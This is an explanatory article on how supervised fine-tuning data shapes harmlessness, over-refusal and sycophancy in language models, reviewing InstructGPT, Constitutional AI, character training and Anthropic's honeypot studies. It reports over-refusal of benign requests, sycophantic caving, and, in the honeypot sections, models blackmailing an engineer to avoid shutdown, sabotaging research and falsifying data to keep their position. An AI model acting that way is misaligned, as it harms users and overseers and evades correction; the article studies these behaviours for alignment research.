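# Supervised fine-tuning for value alignment: how training prompts and responses affect harmlessness and sycophancy

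## What is supervised fine-tuning, and how can it teach values?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. A prompt is the text a model receives, usually a user's question or instruction, and a response is the text that should follow it. Developers assemble thousands or millions of these prompt-response pairs and adjust the model until it gives the listed responses a high probability. They often use SFT to teach format and skills, such as how to answer like a chat assistant, write code, or call a search tool. They also use it to teach conduct, with pairs that can show an assistant declining to help with a poisoning, or telling a user that a calculation is wrong when the user clearly hopes it is right.

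Such pairs of prompts and responses show a value applied in a limited set of situations, but a deployed model will be used in many others. A developer who wants a helpful, harmless assistant that doesn't flatter users therefore has to decide whether to spend money on more prompts, more varied prompts, or better responses. Which of these helps most is an empirical question, and the mechanics of training explain why the answer isn't obvious.

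### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) during pre-training on a very large body of documents. A base model tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. Given a question about how to regain enthusiasm for a career, it may add five more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traced the untruthful and toxic output of GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, partly to the mismatch between its training to predict internet text and users' need for it to do tasks safely.

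OpenAI's remedy was InstructGPT, an early example of the sequence that most developers still follow in some form. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three steps. In the first, the SFT step, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting dataset of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which response a contractor would prefer. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model on its own scored outputs. The reward model scored responses to 31,000 prompts. Contractors liked the RL model best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and raw GPT-3.

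Training on comparisons between responses is called preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, is one form of it. Another is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Recent pipelines have more stages, but SFT still tends to come first. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, starts with SFT, then uses three rounds of RL on reasoning, coding and instruction-following, three more on tool use, and finally RLHF for open-ended quality that automatic checks cannot grade.

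SFT comes before RL because it can demonstrate behaviour that the base model would almost never produce unprompted, such as a polite and well-reasoned refusal, which RL can then refine. *Select and Improve* (2026) explains that SFT maximises the log-probability of responses that somebody supplied, while RL maximises the average reward of responses that the model itself produces. RL can therefore only reinforce behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Later training may undo some of what SFT taught, although in Google's Gemini models the SFT stage sets most of the safety behaviour.

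Both stages build on knowledge the model already has from pre-training. OpenAI said the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. The same is presumably true of values, at least in part. A base model's training documents include both honest doctors and flattering courtiers. The model can imitate either, and fine-tuning shifts which it imitates by default.

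### What the loss rewards

SFT turns imitation into a number to minimise, the loss. For a prompt $x$ and a given response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms (*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, 2026). Training sums this loss over all the pairs in the dataset and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

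Suppose a user writes "I got 54 for 7 × 8, right?" and the dataset's response is "No: 56". Count that as three tokens, and suppose that before training the model gives them these probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier tokens are already in place:

| Token | Probability | Loss ($-\ln p$) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| : | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| 56 | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The total is about 2.53, and the mean per token is about 0.84. (As a check, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, and $-\ln 0.08$ is also about 2.53.)

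The colon accounts for nearly two thirds of the loss, because the model assigned more probability to other punctuation. The word "No", which makes the response honest, accounts for a little over a quarter. Raising the colon's probability by 0.2 would lower the loss by 0.69, while the same increase for "No" would lower it by 0.34. A token's loss depends on the probability the model gave it, not on its moral importance. A model fine-tuned on such pairs therefore learns the punctuation and tone along with the candour, and may learn them faster in the early steps.

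The loss also doesn't account for how bad the alternatives are. When training raises the probability of "No", it takes probability away from other tokens, since the probabilities must sum to one. But the loss doesn't distinguish "Yes" from "banana", because both are just tokens other than the right one. DPO's data, by contrast, would explicitly list the flattering response as the worse of two.

Developers usually compute the loss only on the response tokens and keep the prompt as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes. In the *Rufus-Air* recipe, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion SFT tokens count towards the loss, and the rest are system messages, user turns and tool output. The model therefore gets no direct training in writing prompts, but the prompts still matter a great deal because every probability in the formula is conditional on one.

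The formula has no term for prompts outside the dataset. After training on "No: 56" and a thousand pairs like it, a model might have picked up a tendency to correct arithmetic, to tell users unwelcome truths, or to begin replies with "No". All three tendencies fit the training data about equally well, and they lead to different responses only on new prompts, such as when a user asks for an opinion on a business plan or gets a sum right. Most of the disagreement about SFT and values is about which of the tendencies compatible with the data a model acquires, and which features of the data rule out the unwanted ones.

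Training on one set of prompts can change how a model handles others, because the same parameters produce every response. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on four narrow tasks. One copy learned from 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. By the crudest measure, its internal activations hardly changed (in a late layer, their cosine similarity with the original was 0.98, where 1 means the same direction). When Chopra broke the activations down into finer, interpretable features, the similarity dropped to 0.71. Across the four tasks, some of the disrupted features were unrelated to the training. A change in internal features doesn't necessarily change behaviour, and this model has only one billion parameters, but the result suggests that SFT is not a precise edit that leaves everything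 else alone.

Researchers have to test a model's behaviour to find out whether SFT has taught it a value, because a low loss is not the same thing as good conduct. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out examples was getting worse after one pass, which would normally be a signal to stop, but human ratings of the responses kept improving.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

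A helpful model does what the user needs, which includes working out what the user means when a request is unclear. If a user asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, a helpful model gives five usable ideas. Helpfulness is usually measured by asking judges which of two models' responses to the same prompt they prefer. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the contractors who judged responses in their study had not written most of the prompts, so they could only guess what the users had wanted.

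Harmlessness means not causing harm or helping with it. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives "How do I shoot someone?" as an example of a prompt that a model should refuse. A harmless reply declines, and a good one might also ask whether somebody is in danger. To measure harmlessness, testers give the model a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a person or a judge model labels each response as safe or unsafe. If 6 out of 200 responses are unsafe, the unsafe-response rate is 3%. Some developers instead report the share of harmless responses.

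Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped this because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, they had contractors put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first during the final evaluation, so the training examples demonstrated a somewhat different ranking of values from the one used in the test.

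A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The best-known test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit, such as changing "a Python process" to "a person". When one of the safe prompts asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2, Meta's chat model at the time, replied that the question contained "a harmful and illegal request".

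Llama 2, when given Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. In one partial refusal, it objected to "killing time" at an airport and then suggested ways to pass it. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. The over-refusal rate is 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count, so rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies count refusals the same way. More recently, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) had a judge model sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counted both kinds of refusal.

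The system prompt can also change how a model handles requests without any training, so a fair comparison of two SFT datasets has to hold it fixed. In *XSTest*, Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, and its full refusals fell from 38% to 14%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

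The severe over-refusal of 2023 has largely disappeared from the leading models, but the trade-off remains. According to the same system card, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity-related coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also over-refused more in that area. Improving one rate doesn't always worsen the other. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

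### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or good advice. For example, a user says 7 × 8 is 54, the model corrects this to 56, the user insists, and the model apologises and accepts 54.

Most tests for sycophancy check whether the model's judgement changes with the user's stated view. A tester can write matched prompts that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes this design in its review of the field. If the model's position on a policy switches to match the user's, the user's opinion is influencing its answer. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a variant for personal advice. The model first judges an online post attributed to an unspecified person, then judges the same post presented as the user's own message. The paper counts changes in the verdict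 but ignores changes in warmth or politeness.

These designs catch only part of the behaviour, and one training stage can move different measures in opposite directions. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on open models at successive stages of training:

- Giving way to rebuttals: the model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, then faces four increasingly forceful rebuttals. The score is the rate at which it switches to a wrong answer.
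- Echoing opinions: the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. A score of 50% is neutral.
- Social sycophancy: the user asks for advice or describes a personal conflict. The score reflects how often the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

For Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, SFT lowered the rebuttal score from 59.0% to 50.9%, but raised the opinion score from 72.1% to 84.8% and the social score from 47.5% to 74.5%. The starting values are less reliable than the later ones because base models often produce malformed answers, which Yang and colleagues tried to filter out. SFT therefore appears to reduce sycophancy on the rebuttal test and increase it on the other two, so a claim that a dataset reduces sycophancy is incomplete unless the test is specified.

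Agreement is often right, too, since the user may be correct or may need some sympathy before the bad news. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the early tests for not distinguishing between acknowledging a user's concern and endorsing an unsupported claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a partial fix called SycoDrift, a test that records whether each of the user's claims is valid so that the grader can tell whether agreement is warranted. A model can also be too negative, just as it can refuse too much. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic tracked "wet blanket" responses as well as flattery.

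All these faults can stay hidden in a single exchange and emerge under pressure. Developers therefore also run multi-turn audits, in which one model plays a user over a long conversation, sometimes with simulated tools, and another scores the transcript for misconduct. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 found that it was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. A list of one-line harmful prompts would be unlikely to reveal this. However, the result of such an audit depends on two further models, the simulated user and the judge, and either can be wrong.

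### Prompt count, prompt diversity and response quality

Most of the debate about SFT datasets concerns three properties. Prompt count is the number of distinct prompts. Prompt diversity is how much the prompts vary in topic, wording, format and situation. Response quality is how well the responses show the desired behaviour, including the reasons they give for it.

Imagine a small team that wants to train flattery out of a model. It starts with 100 prompts in which a user shares a poem and asks whether it is good, each with a hurried one-line reply that is honest but bare. The team could improve this dataset in three separate ways, or do what teams usually do:

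| Version | Distinct prompts | Topics | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 100 | Poems | One honest line |
| Higher prompt count | 400 | Poems | One honest line |
| Higher prompt diversity | 100 | Poems, business plans, sums, health beliefs | One honest line |
| Higher response quality | 100 | Poems | Names the weak verse and explains why candour helps |
| Usual practice | 400 | All four topics | Names the weakness and explains why candour helps |

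If the model in the last row flatters less, the team won't know which of the properties caused the improvement. To separate the effects of the three properties fully, it would have to train one model on each of the eight combinations of low and high values, using the same base model and the same tests.

Even in the cleaner rows, more than one factor can change at once. Quadrupling the prompts also quadruples the number of training steps, unless the team goes through the smaller set four times. Writing four replies to each of the 100 poems would produce 400 training examples but leave the prompt count at 100. If the better replies run to 100 tokens and the hurried ones to 20, the text that counts towards the loss grows fivefold, so a gain that looks like the result of quality may come from volume. In the *Rufus-Air* data, the largest category by number of examples contributes far fewer training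 tokens than that count would suggest. If the test includes business plans, the mixed dataset may win because it contains business plans rather than because it is varied.

The effects of dataset size, prompts and responses are hard to separate in the InstructGPT experiments. Ouyang and colleagues compared their SFT model, trained on roughly 13,000 prompts, with versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, the FLAN version won only 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 version 26.8%. The datasets differed in more than size, so this result does not prove that a small, careful dataset beats a huge one. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of OpenAI's prompt data, while classification and question answering, which are common in the academic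 collections, made up about 18%. The responses differed too, since contractors had written OpenAI's demonstrations specifically to train the model. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the SFT model's advantage to the diversity of its inputs and their match with real use, but did not measure how much each contributed.

Cleaner experiments keep the prompts the same and change only one thing about the responses. Kim and Kim split each response in a safety dataset into a stock refusal sentence and the accompanying rationale. Models trained on the rationales alone wrongly refused fewer harmless requests and stayed about as safe. Because the training questions were the same, the difference must come from the responses, but removing the refusal sentence still changes two things, making each response both shorter and better reasoned.

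## How are the responses written, and how much does their quality matter?

Once a developer has chosen the prompts, either people or a model can write the responses for the trained model to imitate. If a model writes them, the developer usually wants better responses than it would give if simply asked. There are several ways to get these, based on different ideas of what a good response is. Anthropic compared several of these methods on one task in 2026. The worst dataset left the model almost as badly behaved as before, while the best nearly eliminated the bad behavior.

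### Human writers

OpenAI paid contractors to write the demonstrations for InstructGPT. Human writers were hard to avoid in 2022 because they can demonstrate behaviour that no existing model shows. But they are slow and expensive, and their errors of judgement end up in the data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often dodged controversial questions. It was trained on ratings from crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

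Responses written by experts aren't always better training examples either. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), small models learned more from summaries by Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, than from summaries by human experts. Legal summarization is very different from value alignment, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that the best-written response is the best one to train on.

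### Context distillation

People need to write less when a few pages of their text can steer a model that writes the rest. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) steered a base model with a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it without trying hard to optimise it, before they had built any tests. The prompt worked, but it took up space in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) and required extra computation at every use. The researchers therefore looked for a way to train its effect into the model.

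Fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations themselves would teach something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its context predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list has learned that such lists are common, and it doesn't expect a new text to open with 64. Context distillation instead trains the model to behave without the prompt as it behaved with it:

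$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the guiding prompt, $X$ is a piece of text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero only when they match.

In this original version, Askell and colleagues used existing text rather than sampled responses, half from pre-training data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They ran their largest model over this text with the prompt in front and stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each position. Then they trained models to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt.

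Developers can also sample responses while the guidance is present, delete the guidance, and fine-tune on the remaining pairs. Take the team from the previous section that wants to train flattery out of a model. Its hidden instruction might be to name the weakest verse of the poem and explain why candour will help. The training example would then contain only the user's poem and the candid reply. For a prompt $x$ and a sampled response $y$, the average SFT loss is

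$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid x, C)}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, C)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + H$$

where $H$, the entropy of the guided responses, doesn't depend on $\theta$. Ordinary SFT on guided samples therefore pursues the same goal as the 2021 method, with samples in place of stored probabilities. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used this version with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The model answered questions with a constitution in view, meaning a written statement of the values and conduct its developer wants. The researchers kept the answers that were consistent with the constitution and trained on them without showing it.

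In the 2021 experiments, the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many tests, but contractors who compared the two still preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. The larger models improved even on questions about harm, although none of the fourteen conversations shows the assistant turning down a dangerous request. A year later Anthropic no longer used context distillation to prepare models for RL because, according to Bai and colleagues, RL brought so much more improvement that distillation added little. That judgement was about one general-purpose prompt, and Anthropic's later experiments with instructions aimed at a specific problem had very different results.

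### Critique and revision

Constitutional AI has a model revise its own responses. Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, and they started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and it answered that hacking into a network invades privacy and may be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, it advised against the idea. They kept only the original request and the revised reply as the training example.

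Bai and colleagues repeated the cycle four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time so that successive revisions addressed different kinds of harm. They used 182,831 red-teaming prompts, which try to provoke a model into harmful output. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these and a model generated the other 140,335. The four rounds produced about 731,000 revised responses. To keep the model useful, they also included two ordinary responses to each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts. They then fine-tuned a base model on all of this data for one pass.

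Crowdworkers who talked to the resulting model found it more harmless than the helpful-only model that had written its training data. They found it less harmless than a model trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and less helpful than either of those models. The RL stage that followed improved harmlessness much more.

The experiments on the revisions themselves are more informative about quality. Bai and colleagues scored responses with a preference model (the reward model in RLHF). Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. From reading the responses, the researchers judged that the first revision removed most of the harm. Using more principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores, though they believed it made the responses more varied. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they critiqued their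 draft first than when they were asked directly for a revision, but for large models the critique made little difference. Even the largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions still tended to be improvements.

These scores measure the training responses, not how a student model would behave after training on each version, and a higher-scoring dataset need not produce a better model. The student also wasn't trained on the critiques, since each training pair contained only the request and a revised reply. When a response leaves out the deliberation that produced it, the student learns only from the conclusion.

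### Introspective transcripts

Another source of training text is the model's own account of its character. Lambert writes in *An Introduction to Character Training* that little public work had explored this approach as of mid-2026. Lambert quotes an interview with Amanda Askell that gives one of the few descriptions of the practice at Anthropic. Askell wrote character traits, and the model generated queries relevant to each trait, produced responses, and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. She compared the procedure to Constitutional AI and said it used no human data.

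Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built the first open version of character training in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, and trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each constitution. The personas range from "flourishing", which is candid and ethical, to "sycophantic" and "misaligned". The method teaches the model whatever character the constitution describes, so any moral quality in the result has to come from the constitution.

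Training began with preference data. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered the same prompts without it, and DPO trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers. The SFT stage came next, and the student wrote all of its data:

- Self-reflection: the student responded to ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. Maiya and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each prompt.
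- Self-interaction: the student held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, usually with little or no guidance on the topic.

This produced 12,000 transcripts, 10,000 of which shared just ten prompts. Maiya and colleagues found that the prose varied far more in the conversations than in the biographies, and they report that including the conversations improved the trained model's writing.

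To see how firmly the character held, they let the original, untrained model answer a user's first question and had the trained model continue after the user asked to hear more. A classifier then guessed the persona from the continuation. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, shows how recognisable the character still was:

| Model | DPO only | DPO and introspective SFT |
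|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A judge model also rated the fully trained models as more coherent than the DPO-only ones in 75% to 88% of comparisons. However, introspective SFT adds 12,000 transcripts and another round of training, so the comparison can't show that introspection is better than an equal amount of other in-character text. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the transcripts to test this. Another limitation is that their main tests measure whether a model stays in character, and a model that sounds ethical might still give dangerous help.

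### Anthropic's honeypot experiments

The clearest evidence on response quality comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes acted seriously unethically as agents, when they used tools to pursue a goal with little supervision. In one staged scenario, a model reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it can blackmail the engineer. This is a honeypot evaluation, which offers the model a tempting unethical action and records whether the model takes it. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the misalignment rate over three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

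Kutasov and colleagues first tried to train directly against the misaligned behavior. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the tests, each of which gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then sampled responses from the model, used a judge model to discard those in which the assistant took the unethical option, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens). Although every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test, misalignment fell only to 15%.

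Choosing the transcripts by their scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this preference model, much like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good conduct in such situations. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that removing the harmful actions from a set of tool-use transcripts didn't meaningfully reduce the misalignment that training on them induced in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A model can evidently learn bad conduct from the text that remains after such filtering.

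The large improvement came from context distillation. Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt while sampling responses to the honeypots, then removed it before training. They tried instructions on single themes, such as honesty, transparency or deference to human decisions, and one that combined six of them. The combined instruction describes an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception and argues openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. It worked best, and cut the misalignment rate to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such data instead of 29 million, the rate fell to about 1%. (Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, calls this "rewriting the responses", but according to the full report the researchers sampled fresh ones.)

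Sample transcripts illustrate the difference between plain and guided responses. In a plain one, the assistant assesses damage to fishing boats, and staff emails suggest that it sabotage a competing system. It spends most of its reasoning on its goals and its rival's safety record, then declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity. In a guided one, an assistant responsible for security could falsify performance data to save its position. It also refuses, but explains at more length why it must. It lists its obligations, acknowledges that the comparison with its rival is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels.

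Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in a response matter more than the action. They mean the reasons in the visible response, since they had turned off the model's separate thinking mode. The reasons also have to be good, because a model can reason in writing and still act harmfully. In one transcript from before the training, the model described blackmail as "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because it considered its goal important.

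### The "difficult advice" dataset

A model trained on near-copies of a test may learn to pass the test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because recent attacks have moved faster than the approval process. The assistant declines to name a threshold and explains why the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It also suggests ways to speed up approval and to automate only the easily reversible measures.

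Claude wrote the data in six steps:

1. It divided Anthropic's constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. For each section, it invented scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. It drafted the prompts.
4. It reviewed and rewrote the prompts, for example to remove background that a real user would leave out.
5. It wrote an initial response under a hidden instruction that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
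6. It reread the whole transcript beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it as closely as possible.

The last two steps are context distillation followed by a revision in the manner of Constitutional AI.

Training on three million tokens of this data reduced the honeypot rate to about 1%, matching the result from the 85 million tokens of guided honeypots. The model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct. The drop in the honeypot rate is striking because the dataset contains only conversations with a user, while the assistant acts alone in the honeypots.

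Kutasov and colleagues then removed individual steps. The misalignment rate was 2% without prompt rewriting (step 4), which was within the margin of error, and 19% without response rewriting (step 6). The untrained model scored 22%, so the dataset without its final step achieved only 3 of the 21 percentage points of improvement.

The rewriter was Claude Sonnet 4, the same model whose misalignment the researchers were trying to reduce. They used it because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct in question. The better responses therefore came from giving the same model the relevant principles and a second attempt, rather than from using a more capable model.

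The 19% figure is also evidence that context distillation doesn't always work well. Training on responses written under a hidden instruction reduced the rate to 3% when the training prompts resembled the test, but had very little effect when the prompts were requests for advice. The reason is unclear because the hidden instructions also differed. A student may need much more explicit principles to apply them in a different kind of situation.

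### Which comparisons isolate the responses?

Several things changed between these datasets, and only some of the comparisons are about response quality alone:

| Comparison | Misalignment rates | Were the prompts the same? | What else differed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots: plain or guided responses | 15% and 3% | Same pool, but filtered separately | Possibly the conduct shown as well as the reasons |
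| Guided honeypots: 29M or 85M tokens | 3% and 1% | Probably more of them in the larger set | Amount of training |
| Guided honeypots (85M) or difficult advice (3M) | About 1% for both | No | Situation, format, amount of data, how Claude wrote the responses |
| Advice: with or without prompt rewriting | 1% and 2% | No | The responses, since they answer different prompts |
| Advice: with or without response rewriting | 1% and 19% | Yes | Possibly response length |

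The last row is the cleanest test, and it shows the largest effect. The first row is nearly as clean a test. Its two datasets contained almost the same amount of text, so volume can't explain the gap. Kutasov and colleagues also got similar results when they repeated some measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset. But a prompt stayed in a dataset only if its response passed the filter. If the hidden instruction helped the model resist the most tempting honeypots, the guided dataset would have kept more of the hard cases, and its advantage would be partly due to the prompts.

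By contrast, the comparison between honeypots and difficult advice can't show that one set of responses was better than the other, because almost everything about the two datasets differed. The 28-fold reduction in tokens may be due as much to the change of situation as to the writing. The small effect of prompt rewriting also doesn't mean that prompts are unimportant. The experiment compared polished and unpolished prompts on the same scenarios, and didn't vary the number of prompts or their range of topics.

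Even the clean comparisons don't show which aspect of the responses caused the effect. The combined instruction asked for transparency and deference to humans, so it probably changed both what the assistant did and how it justified it. Likewise, a response rewritten to fit the constitution might give better advice, better reasons, or both. To test reasons alone, a researcher would have to keep the recommended action constant and remove only the explanation. Kim and Kim did something close to this for refusals, and they also got better results with explanations.

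Khursheed and colleagues found less evidence that explaining rules helps. They trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions with the same rules but different justifications. One gave no reason for the rules, another said only that they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from a value. The resulting models differed little in misalignment, honesty or capability. This weakens any general claim that explaining rules makes models behave better, but it doesn't directly contradict the Anthropic result, because Kutasov and colleagues changed the responses themselves rather than the reasons in a constitution. Khursheed and colleagues also trained on documents and used RL, so they didn't test SFT alone. They studied a single model and trained it once per constitution. The value they used to justify the rules, loyalty to American interests, was also odd, and it might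 help a model less than an explanation of whom a harmful act would hurt.

The Anthropic experiments used only Claude models and three families of staged scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers' models may respond differently. A drop from 19% to 1% is too large to dismiss on those grounds, but the same rewriting step may not have as large an effect on other behaviors, such as flattery.

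### Is low perplexity a kind of quality?

In the largest controlled study of SFT data, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of a dataset predicted improvement on 12 benchmarks. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. They used ten datasets of general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks, and sampled either 1,000 or 20,000 examples from each.

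Harada and colleagues found that the best predictor of the gains was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. It predicted them better than the length of the examples or their similarity in meaning to the benchmark. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss per token, so the reply "No: 56" in the previous section, with a mean loss of about 0.84, has a perplexity of about 2.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains. LIMA, a small dataset that its makers had carefully curated, brought no substantial advantage over Alpaca and UltraChat, two collections of model-written responses.

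This is a correlation across whole datasets. Alpaca differs from a mathematics collection in its prompts, its responses and its purpose, so the study can't say what would happen if a developer replaced the responses and kept the prompts. Studies that do keep the prompts the same point in a similar direction, although none of them concerns values:

- In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students learned from different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark and produced the weakest student, at 19.7. A mid-ranked teacher produced the best one, at 22.8.
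- For reasoning tasks, *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) recommends the teacher whose responses have the lowest average loss on their early tokens under the pre-trained student.
- The legal summaries by Qwen3-14B had lower perplexity under the student models than the experts' summaries did, and the ranking by perplexity matched the ranking by training results.
- In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025), model-written responses damaged a model's other abilities less than the reference answers did. Excluding the most surprising tokens from training gave a comparable benefit.

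A plausible explanation is that training on a surprising response changes the model a lot at once. Some of that change teaches the intended behavior, but much of it teaches an unfamiliar style. For example, the colon in "No: 56" accounted for most of the loss.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from responses that probably had higher perplexity. They report no perplexities, but the way they made their datasets suggests this order. The model itself wrote the plain honeypot responses with no extra guidance, so they should have had some of the lowest perplexities of any text it could train on, yet they worked badly. The guided and rewritten responses worked far better, although they had moved away from the model's default behaviour and so presumably had higher perplexity. This suggests that low perplexity is not all that matters.

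There is also a mathematical reason why the perplexity rule must fail at the extreme. Suppose a developer trains a model on its own unfiltered samples. The average direction in which they push the parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

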